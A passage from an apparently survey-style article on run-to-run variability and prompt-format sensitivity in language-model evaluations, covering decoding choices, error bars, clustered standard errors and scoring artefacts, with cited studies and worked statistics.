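Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, using random sampling. Of the 617 replies that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The chance that two such replies picked at random would both use the river is about 72%, since $0.851^2 \approx 0.72$. The replies were sampled independently, which changes a model's output far more than a rounding error usually does. If independent samples usually share an idea, a small disturbance will often leave that idea intact. But time was among the least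 varied of the 12 topics in the study, so ideas may change more easily on other topics.

Repeated rewriting provides more direct evidence of convergence. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a two-round cycle, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. A sentence about the US Senate, for instance, alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

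Wang and colleagues measured this with a score that equals 1 when every version exactly matches the one two rounds before. Most of the models they report scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The pattern held at higher temperatures, with different prompts and even when they switched models from round to round. It also mostly held when they altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

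This is possible in the paraphrasing test because the model replaces the whole text in every round, so it can remove an earlier change, and because its instructions tell it to preserve the meaning. Ordinary replies lack both features. Wang and colleagues also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which favours familiar wording. When they chose less probable candidates, the cycles weakened, but the paraphrases kept less of the meaning.

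A third experiment measured how long a prompt continues to influence a text. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and recorded the probability of each token. One new prompt was a slightly reworded request for the poem, and another was a request to rate it.

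The rephrased request changed a token's probability by an average of 0.010, and the request for a rating changed it by 0.034. The effect of the rating prompt faded with position $x$ in the poem, approximately as

$$y = 0.0427\, e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

This curve falls from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. As the poem grew, the model's predictions depended more on the poem and less on the request. It is unclear how far the effect would eventually fall, because the poems were short and the fitted curves varied a lot between prompts. When Marklová and colleagues repeated the test on four more models, the effect of the rating prompt also faded, but in two of them it stayed clearly larger than the effect of a rephrased request.

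It would be a mistake to conclude that two freely written texts come back together after they diverge. The experiment compares the probability of the same token, $y_t$, after the same earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$, with only the prompts $a$ and $b$ differing:

$$p(y_t \mid a, y_{<t}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y_t \mid b, y_{<t})$$

Each new token adds to the text that the two cases share, which naturally makes the predictions more alike. In free generation, the second run has its own earlier tokens, $y'_{<t}$, once the texts have diverged. The comparison is then between

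$$p(\,\cdot \mid a, y_{<t}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\,\cdot \mid b, y'_{<t})$$

If the hedgehog has fallen asleep in one poem and got lost in a wood in the other, each continuation has to follow from its own story. As the prompt loses influence, those earlier lines matter more, so the same loss of influence could keep the two poems different.

The result does support the narrower conclusion that a small change to the prompt is less likely to alter the next token if it hasn't altered the first 100, although a near tie could still make the texts diverge. This fits the experiment by Jaca and colleagues, in which a disturbance died out if both runs had written the same tokens by the time the model could no longer access the prompt.

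### When cancelling flips still matter

Flips can cancel without anything in the model balancing them. Suppose a share $f$ of $n$ results flips between two runs, and each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others. The score then typically changes by about

$$\sqrt{f/n}$$

For the 600 mathematics problems, with $f = 0.098$, this is about 1.3 percentage points. In the refusal study, with flip rates of 1.0% to 4.3% on two sets of 100 requests, the difference between the sets would typically change by 1.4 to 2.9 points from one run to the next. The observed range of 1 to 6 points over several runs is consistent with chance. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the cancellation in their tests may not occur under other conditions.

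Stable total scores can hide many changed items, which is the main objection to relying on them. Fang and colleagues varied the guidance scale, a decoding setting of their diffusion models, on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across settings, but switching between two settings changed whether the answer was correct on an average of 6.6% of the questions. Because people choose the guidance scale deliberately, this result shows that totals can hide changes, but not how often accidental differences cause them. Changing the type of GPU had a smaller effect of the same kind. On another reasoning test, one model scored 73.48% on both types, although 0.63% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect.

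When answers that flip from right to wrong are offset by answers that flip from wrong to right, the average score on a large test changes little. Hu and Tang recalculated one comparison on GSM8K using the average starting score over all runs instead of each run's own, and the difference between two methods changed only from 5.75 points to 5.71.

Scores change much more on small tests. With 16 problems and the same 9.8% flip rate, the formula gives a typical change of almost 8 points. A developer comparing two prompts on such a test could easily prefer the worse one because of rounding.

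Averages are also the wrong measure when individual replies matter. A student who gets a wrong solution isn't helped by another student getting a right one, and refusing one harmful request doesn't undo the harm of answering another. Similarly, engineers can't tell from an unchanged total which answers a software update has broken, and even a list of changed answers will include some that would have changed without the update.

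## Fourth view: variation should be measured as a distribution

An engineer who compares a model's answers before and after a software update can see which ones changed, but not how likely each answer was before the update. Suppose the old version answered one question correctly 95% of the time and another 51% of the time. It could easily get both right in a single test. If the new version then gets both wrong, the first failure suggests a fault, but the second means little because the old version also failed that question almost half the time.

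According to the fourth view, a test should measure the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that a language model assigns to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. A single reply, whether sampled or greedy, doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons to evaluations that treat a random process as a fixed function.

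### How greedy decoding can misstate a model's ability

Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable answer. A model might word the right answer in three ways, each with a probability of 20% and a different first token, and the wrong answer in one way, with a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding then always gives the wrong answer, although 60% of sampled replies are right. Greedy decoding can also overstate accuracy. If the right answer has a single wording with a probability of 60%, greedy decoding is always right, but users who sample get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

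Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how greedy decoding can distort the score on a whole test. In one example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an average score of about 67%. Greedy decoding raises the score to 75% because the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. Miller therefore advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. When the whole answer is a single token, they can avoid sampling noise by recording the probability of the right token instead of generating text.

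### The experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS*

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a much broader case against deterministic inference, aimed directly at Thinking Machines Lab. They distinguish three goals: bitwise determinism, where every run gives identical output; distributional reproducibility, where individual replies vary but the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same; and semantic stability, where the meaning or the result stays the same. They accept bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning. Elsewhere they prefer the other two, because one fixed reply can hide both a model's abilities and its dangerous failures.

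Each of their main experiments compares one greedy reply with a score based on several sampled replies:

| Task | Score based on several samples | Example, greedy → several samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded language-understanding questions | Majority answer of 10 | Claude keeps 79–82% → 85–91% of its original accuracy |
| Labelling sentiment and sarcasm | Majority answer of 16 | Most models gain 8 to 22 points |
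| Summaries that must follow instructions | Best of 8 | LLaMA-3 succeeds on 48% → 64% |
| Mathematics and yes/no reasoning | Any of 16 correct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill scores 67% → 82% |
| Harmful requests | Any of 8 harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill fails on 3% → 28% |

Most of these differences seem to come from having more replies to choose from, and greedy decoding probably accounts for little of them. Comparing one greedy reply with one sampled reply would isolate the effect of greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues describe this condition for the summaries but leave it out of their results table. Their other charts suggest that one sampled reply does about as well as a greedy one. For Mistral-7B, the advantage of voting falls towards zero with fewer than four samples, and for many models the success rate of attacks is close to zero with one sample.

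The method of choosing also matters. A majority vote is a fair test because it estimates the model's most frequent answer without using the correct one. For the summaries, the program picked the best of eight using the same measures that define success. One of these is a comparison with a human-written summary, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right is an even weaker measure of ability. One of the three reasoning tests consists of yes/no questions, and 16 coin tosses would produce the right answer to such a question at least once with a probability of 99.998%.

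For safety, however, counting any harmful reply makes sense, since an attacker can keep asking and may need only one. If each reply independently has a chance $q$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If the probability $q$ of a harmful reply is 1%, the chance of at least one in 16 attempts is about 15%. If the greedy reply is harmless, evaluators who use greedy decoding will find no risk, however often they repeat the test. Sampling only one reply misses the danger 99% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to sample many replies.

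That conclusion follows from the formula alone, and the experiments support it less than the table suggests. Joshi and colleagues describe the reasoning values as simulated, refer to "our simulations" when presenting the attack rates, and label a chart of sentiment and sarcasm accuracy as a placeholder.

None of the experiments tests batch-invariant kernels, either. Joshi and colleagues equate greedy decoding with the deterministic inference that Thinking Machines Lab advocates, but a majority vote over 16 seeds works just as well on a deterministic server as on a nondeterministic one.

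### Questions, wordings and runs

Evaluators who collect many replies still have to work out how precise their average is. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$ and an average of $\bar{s}$, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is

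$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

When every score is 0 or 1, the standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A model that gets 80% of 500 questions right has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Miller divides the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. The same reasoning extends to wording. With $n$ questions, $m$ random wordings of each question and $K$ runs of each wording, the variance is

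$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nmK}$$

Here $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between wordings of one question, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between runs of one wording. Extra runs reduce only the last term, extra wordings reduce the last two, and extra questions reduce all three. The first term drops out for an engineer who cares only about the questions in the test.

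Greedy decoding removes the last term, the variance between runs, but it can raise the variance between questions by the same amount. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Under greedy decoding every score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4, the sum of the two. The total uncertainty is the same as for one sampled answer per question, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

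### Ten prompts run a hundred times each

Runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of runs of different prompts. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If $N$ runs form clusters of $K$, and any two runs in a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. For 10 prompts run 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.3, this is $1000/(1 + 99 \times 0.3)$, or about 33. With a success rate near 50%, an evaluator who ignores the clusters will calculate a standard error of 1.6 points when the correct figure is 8.8.

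Most of those runs added little information. Running each prompt ten times would have taken a tenth as many runs and given the equivalent of 27 independent ones. More runs of the same prompts could not raise that number above 33.3. Running a thousand unrelated prompts once each would have given 1,000 independent runs.

Evaluators rarely know the correlation in advance. Miller estimates its effect from the data. For a large test, the method amounts to adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster $c$, squaring each cluster's total and adding up the squares:

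$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sqrt{\sum_c \Big( \sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s}) \Big)^2}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the total number of scores. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, so the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

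According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formulas, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. With only ten prompts, even the corrected figure of 8.8 points is rough.

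### How reliably models answer reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, October 2026) measured how the wording of questions affects the answers of more than 20 models on six tests. One language model rewrote each question, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with 97% to 98% of the decisions they reviewed. The team defines a question's accessibility, $A$, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. Averaged over questions, the chance that the model answers at least one of $k$ random wordings correctly is $\mathbb{E}[1-(1-A)^k]$, and the chance that it answers all of them correctly is $\mathbb{E}[A^k]$.

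Two models with the same average can differ widely on these measures. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in 60% of its wordings. If each question is asked in five wordings, the first model answers 60% of questions correctly at least once, and it answers those same questions correctly every time. The second answers 99% of questions correctly at least once but only 8% correctly every time. The second model is more useful to someone who can check answers and try again, while the first is more useful to someone who can't.

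Such reversals are common. The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the median model got 37% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others.

Faghih and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of sampling by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's score differed between two runs of the same wording 6.6% of the time, and between two different wordings 17.2% of the time. Scores differed more often between wordings than between runs of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the other, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

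These rates supply numbers for the variance formula. When scores are 0 or 1, the chance that two of them disagree is twice their variance, so $\sigma_R^2$ is about 0.033 and $\sigma_W^2$ about 0.053. If the model gets half the questions right, the total variance is 0.25, which leaves 0.164 for $\sigma_Q^2$. The standard error, in percentage points, then depends on how an evaluator spends 1,000 replies:

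| Use of 1,000 replies | Error as an estimate for all such questions | Error for the tested questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 wording, 10 runs | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 questions, 10 wordings, 1 run | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 wording, 1 run | 1.6 | 0.9 |

New questions help most, and when there are none left, new wordings help more than reruns. Testing several wordings need not take more computation. Faghih and colleagues tried two wordings on half the questions, which takes the same computation as one ordinary test. On every test except the smallest, which had 106 questions, this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as the ordinary method estimated accuracy.

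### Comparing prompts when the wording adds noise

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, points out that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question. If two models tend to fail the same questions, the effect of question difficulty partly cancels out when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's. In Miller's example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

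Pairing isn't enough when many replies depend on the same wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies simulated market surveys, in which language models play shoppers and answer yes or no to a product. Fifty simulated shoppers who read the same sentence don't give fifty independent opinions, because a phrase that sways one often sways the others.

Helm and Priebe split 50 ways of asking for sneakers into two groups and compared random selections from each. The product was the same, so any preference between the groups was a false alarm. The sign test is a standard method that counts how many shoppers favour each side. With 50 shoppers, it found a significant difference in 31% to 72% of trials for nine of the ten models, when it should have done so in 5%. The tenth model always answered yes.

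Their own test treats each wording as one observation. For each wording $j$, it averages the difference between messages A and B over all the shoppers to get $d_j$, and then averages over the $M$ wordings:

$$T = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j$$

If the messages are equally appealing, each $d_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The program therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates $T$ each time. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as far from zero as the original $T$. If all ten wordings in a survey favour A, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is about 0.2%. On the sneaker data with 50 shoppers, this test raised false alarms in 2% to 8% of trials for every model except the one that always answered yes.

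Extra wordings again helped more than extra runs. In the comparison of sneakers with boots, Qwen-3 14B showed a significant difference in 67% of trials with five wordings run 20 times each, and in all trials with 20 wordings run five times each. Part of this gap comes from the test, which is coarse with five wordings because they allow only 32 sign patterns.

### Fixing the noise or averaging over it

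Defenders of determinism reply that error bars based on repeated runs mix the model's own uncertainty with the server's rounding. They would remove the rounding differences first, because averaging does not correct a fault. If a faulty kernel spoils 2% of replies, more runs only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

Faghih and colleagues' greedy reruns support this reply where individual questions matter. The team repeated its school mathematics test, with 6,596 wordings of 902 questions, using the same settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results flipped, depending on the model. The flips went about equally in both directions, so accuracy didn't shift systematically. But the accessibility estimate changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, because one flip among about seven wordings is enough to change it. By comparison, switching on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models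 changed the estimate for 27% of questions on average, though some of that is probably rerun noise, which a deterministic server would have prevented.

The reply is much weaker when evaluators sample. If a model has a chance $p$ of success, the variance between runs is $p(1-p)$ whatever causes the variation, so rounding matters only if it changes $p$. Even if rounding raised $p$ from 0.70 to 0.71, the variance would fall only from 0.210 to 0.206. A rounding difference that affects a whole test in the same way is more serious. If one server's arithmetic gives $p = 0.70$ and another's gives $p = 0.71$, extra runs on either server will not remove the difference.

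The two positions are compatible in most evaluations. Joshi and colleagues want variability to reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise", and sampling with many seeds on a deterministic server comes close to that.

Whether determinism is worth the slowdown remains in dispute. At the 34% slowdown that LMSYS measured, the same computing time produces a quarter fewer replies. If each reply answers a different question, the standard error grows by 16%. Someone estimating an average success rate would do better to use that time for more questions, since rounding adds so little to the error. An engineer who needs to know which individual answers an update changed has a much better reason to accept the slowdown.

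## Does prompt formatting change what a model can do or only how it is scored?

Adding a space to a prompt may change the model's answer, even on a deterministic server. Test scores can also depend heavily on formatting choices that carry no meaning, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer". A new format might lower the score because it makes the model worse at the task, or because the program marking the test fails to recognise correct answers.

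### Early findings on separators and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats. It keeps a prompt's wording but varies the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separators after them, the spacing between fields and the style of numbering. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and tested them on the same questions with the same worked examples. They called the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats the spread.

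Across several open models, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The spread compares the best format with the worst, so noise alone would produce some of it. If a tenth of the results flipped at random between any two formats, ten formats tested on 1,000 questions would typically have a spread of about 2 points. The median spread of 7.5 points is well above that. The 76-point spread is the most extreme result from dozens of tasks and several models, so a user is unlikely to see one close to that size.

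No format was good in general. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy didn't change smoothly between formats either. In sequences of three formats, each one small change from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

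In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) measured both average accuracy and how many individual answers changed. They gave GPT-3.5 11,000 items from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and judging grammar, at temperature 0. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, or about 5%, but lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Asking for a particular output format changed at least 10% of the answers. Accuracy was 79.6% with no format requested, 74.4% with XML and 73.2% with CSV.

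The study doesn't report a rerun of the unchanged prompt, so some of these answers might have changed anyway. When Hu and Tang reran short labelling tasks, at most 1.5% of the results changed. If GPT-3.5 was about as stable, the extra space caused most of the 500 changes, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed.

### One character between worked examples

Many tests put a few worked examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 symbols such as the comma, the hash sign and the line break. They measured the effect on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and on ARC-Challenge, the science test:

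| Model | MMLU, worst to best separator | MMLU spread (points) | ARC-Challenge spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% to 52.0% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% to 60.2% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% to 65.0% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% to 80.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% to 78.6% | 45.6 | Not reported |

Changing the separator could put any of the ranked models first on MMLU. But the spreads in scores exaggerate how much an ordinary choice matters. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its worst score, with the question mark, was more than four standard deviations below that average, so this one symbol accounts for over half of the variance.

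Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a task in which the prompt lists keys and values and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct key's attention score relative to the other keys was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. The team concludes that a good separator steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. That is plausible, but the measurement covers one model and two separators, and it shows only that attention and accuracy rose together.

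Naming the separator in the prompt was the most effective remedy. On a test of common-sense questions, adding one such sentence raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 29.9% to 57.8% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 52.2% to 77.8%. The gains on ARC-Challenge were only 1.5 to 5 points. Line breaks and exclamation marks also worked well as separators without any explanation, while further training with varied separators didn't help. The added sentence contained no information about the questions, so the models could probably already answer many of them but had trouble separating one example from the next.

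### Right answers that the scorer misreads

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the tests. They criticise rigid answer matching and likelihood scoring, in which researchers take the permitted option that the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of marking a written reply.

Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is B". It might give "The" a probability of 97% as the first token, "A" 1.2% and "B" 0.8%. Likelihood scoring, which compares only the answer letters, would record A, although the written answer would have been B. A format that makes the model start with a letter would fix the score without changing what the model can do.

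Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions. For each set, they wrote 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When the judge graded its replies, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates produce the same ranking, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

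An ordinary scoring program can also achieve this if it recognises equivalent expressions. The team's program could do so for a set of competition mathematics problems, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a language model scored the answers. A language model judge can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when the model judged its own answers, and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

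In one of Sclar and colleagues' most extreme examples, a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Under likelihood scoring, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When the team scored the text that the model wrote, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The better format changed with the scoring method, so at least one of these large differences must depend on the scoring.

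Better scoring doesn't remove every effect, though. In the same study, likelihood scoring always produced one of the permitted answers, yet the median spread was still 7.5 points. When Sclar and colleagues scored the written text instead, accuracy was closely related to how often the model gave any permitted answer, right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.96 for one Falcon model. Many of the outputs without a permitted answer contained no answer at all, so misread answers can't explain those failures.

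### Models that misunderstand the requested format

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, came across this second problem while studying a method that runs a model's layers in a different order. The original instructions for their mathematics test asked for the final answer in a box and showed an example box containing the word ANSWER. In 43.8% of its replies, Qwen3-8B copied the word ANSWER into the box instead of giving a number, so no scorer could find a right answer in those replies.

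The team compared six prompt wordings on six models, using 10,000 problems, greedy decoding and a limit of 50 tokens per reply. The table shows three of the wordings. The figures in brackets are the share of replies with no real answer in a box.

| Model | Original instruction | Instruction from another study | Original plus one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3% (3%) | 2.0% (89%) | 19.3% (2%) |
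| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% (99.5%) | 22.1% (2%) | 22.6% (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% (43%) | 35.0% (0%) | 37.0% (0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% (44%) | 5.1% (91%) | 33.7% (0%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% (98%) | 31.2% (46%) | 34.8% (40%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% (2%) | 16.0% (26%) | 19.2% (0%) |

The worked example asked for 1+1 and showed a 2 in the box. It taught the models no mathematics, but it almost eliminated the copying and raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 11 points. Llama-3.2-3B, which had rarely failed to fill the box, did not improve.

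The ranking of the models also changed with the wording. Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-3B by 22 points with the original instruction but lost by 17 with the instruction from the other study. The second comparison also used a different scoring program and wrapped the prompt in each model's chat markers, so the wording may not explain all of the reversal. But the bracketed figures show that both gaps came mainly from replies without an answer.

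These formatting failures had already affected a published result. An earlier system chose a layer order for each question and appeared to make models more accurate. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original instruction and found that the gain came only from repairing the format of the answers. Wherever the system helped, a single fixed layer order did better.

A format failure still matters when software has to read the reply. A program that reads the answer from a box can't use a correct explanation with no boxed number. But a developer can often fix such a failure with one example, which wouldn't work if the model couldn't do the mathematics.

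### Answers whose content changes

In Hua and colleagues' own data, some answers change with the template. Human raters marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each of the six sets, in all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the reply was right in some templates and wrong in others. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The raters judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, so rigid matching can't explain these changes.

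With 12 templates, a single unusual reply is enough to put a question in this group. The chance that two templates disagree is easier to compare with other flip rates. Hua and colleagues report the agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa, $\kappa$, which is 1 when all templates give the same result. If a share $p$ of all replies is right, two randomly chosen templates give different results on a share

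$$(1-\kappa) \times 2p(1-p)$$

of the questions. Over all six sets, $\kappa$ was 0.81, so this share can't be more than about 9%. Hu and Tang saw flip rates almost as high as 10% on school mathematics without changing the prompt at all, so rounding could account for part of the disagreement.

The claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact therefore holds better for average scores than for individual answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's average score hardly changed between templates, although for about one question in seven, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in the reruns.

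A format can also change the content of an answer by changing how much the model reasons first. On the hardest level of the mathematics test, Qwen3-32B scored 5.6% with the 50-token limit, and 75% of its replies ended before giving a boxed answer. Westerhoff and colleagues found a fixed layer order that made the model put its answer first, which raised the score to 12.6%. With the ordinary layer order and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model had more room to work out the problem and scored 37.0%, even though a third of its replies still had no boxed answer.

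### What irrelevant prompts show

If formatting affects only the scoring, a prompt unrelated to the task shouldn't improve the answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for unrelated prompts that do. A language model wrote 24 candidates on subjects such as secret rituals or watchmen's notes, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The researchers tested the rest, kept the best five and had the model write variations on them, repeating this for three rounds.

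Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven tests with the winning prompts, 68.0% with prompts from a program that optimises relevant instructions, and at most 60.1% with standard strategies such as asking the model to think step by step. On GPQA, the model scored 55.2% with prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts, and 41.1% with the best standard strategy.

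But each prompt still included relevant instructions to answer the question directly and finish with the answer in a fixed form, and the gibberish kept just enough English to convey them. Those instructions may account for much of the gain. With the standard strategies, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47% to 83% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 89% in Jones's test of similar problems. The larger model could presumably solve most of the problems it missed, so its low scores probably reflect replies that were incomplete or in the wrong form.

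The prompts also failed when the team moved them to other tests. OLMo-3-7B got 90% of the mathematics problems right with a prompt found for that test, but 14% with one found for medical questions. Two smaller models scored 2% or less on the same problems with the medical prompt found for OLMo. The medical test is multiple-choice, so its prompts probably made the models end their answers with a letter when the mathematics test needed a number.

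Batorski and colleagues tested parts of the prompts they had found for Qwen3.5-0.8B on a set of murder mysteries. The formatting rule alone left accuracy close to chance, but accuracy rose when they added the parts that set a role, a duty and a tone. Some of the irrelevant text therefore seems to have changed the answers themselves, not just their format, at least in this very small model.

The team could also steer which answer the model chose. Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions with one type of prompt, compared with 92.2% with an explicit instruction to pick the first answer. The first type of prompt clearly changed the content of the answers, but it contained hints about the goal. The instructions for writing these prompts suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". Gibberish prompts, which couldn't carry that hint, produced option A only 56.7%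 of the time.

### A theory of why equivalent prompts get different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer's token, and let $\Delta h$ be the difference between the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer. For small differences,

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \times \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

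The first factor on the right measures how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If their product is close to zero, the correct token must have almost the same probability under both prompts.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The model's response to changes weakened, but the product of the distance and the response still increased. In contrast, an image classifier brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because the models move equivalent prompts apart. When they forced the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell.

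The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large product doesn't guarantee a large change. The approximation may also be poor for states as far apart as 70. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a length of 1, so their distances could not exceed 2. The language model's distances were clearly not on that scale, and they could have grown partly because the states became larger.

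The theory can't distinguish a change in the answer from a change in how the reply begins. The probability that the next token is "B" falls if the model switches its answer to C, but it also falls if the model begins its reply with "The answer is B". The theory may therefore explain why likelihood scores are so unstable, which fits Hua and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that the models' answers are unstable too.

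The paper also found that, in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. The same caution applies here, because a template that raises the logits of all four options equally doesn't change which option has the highest logit.

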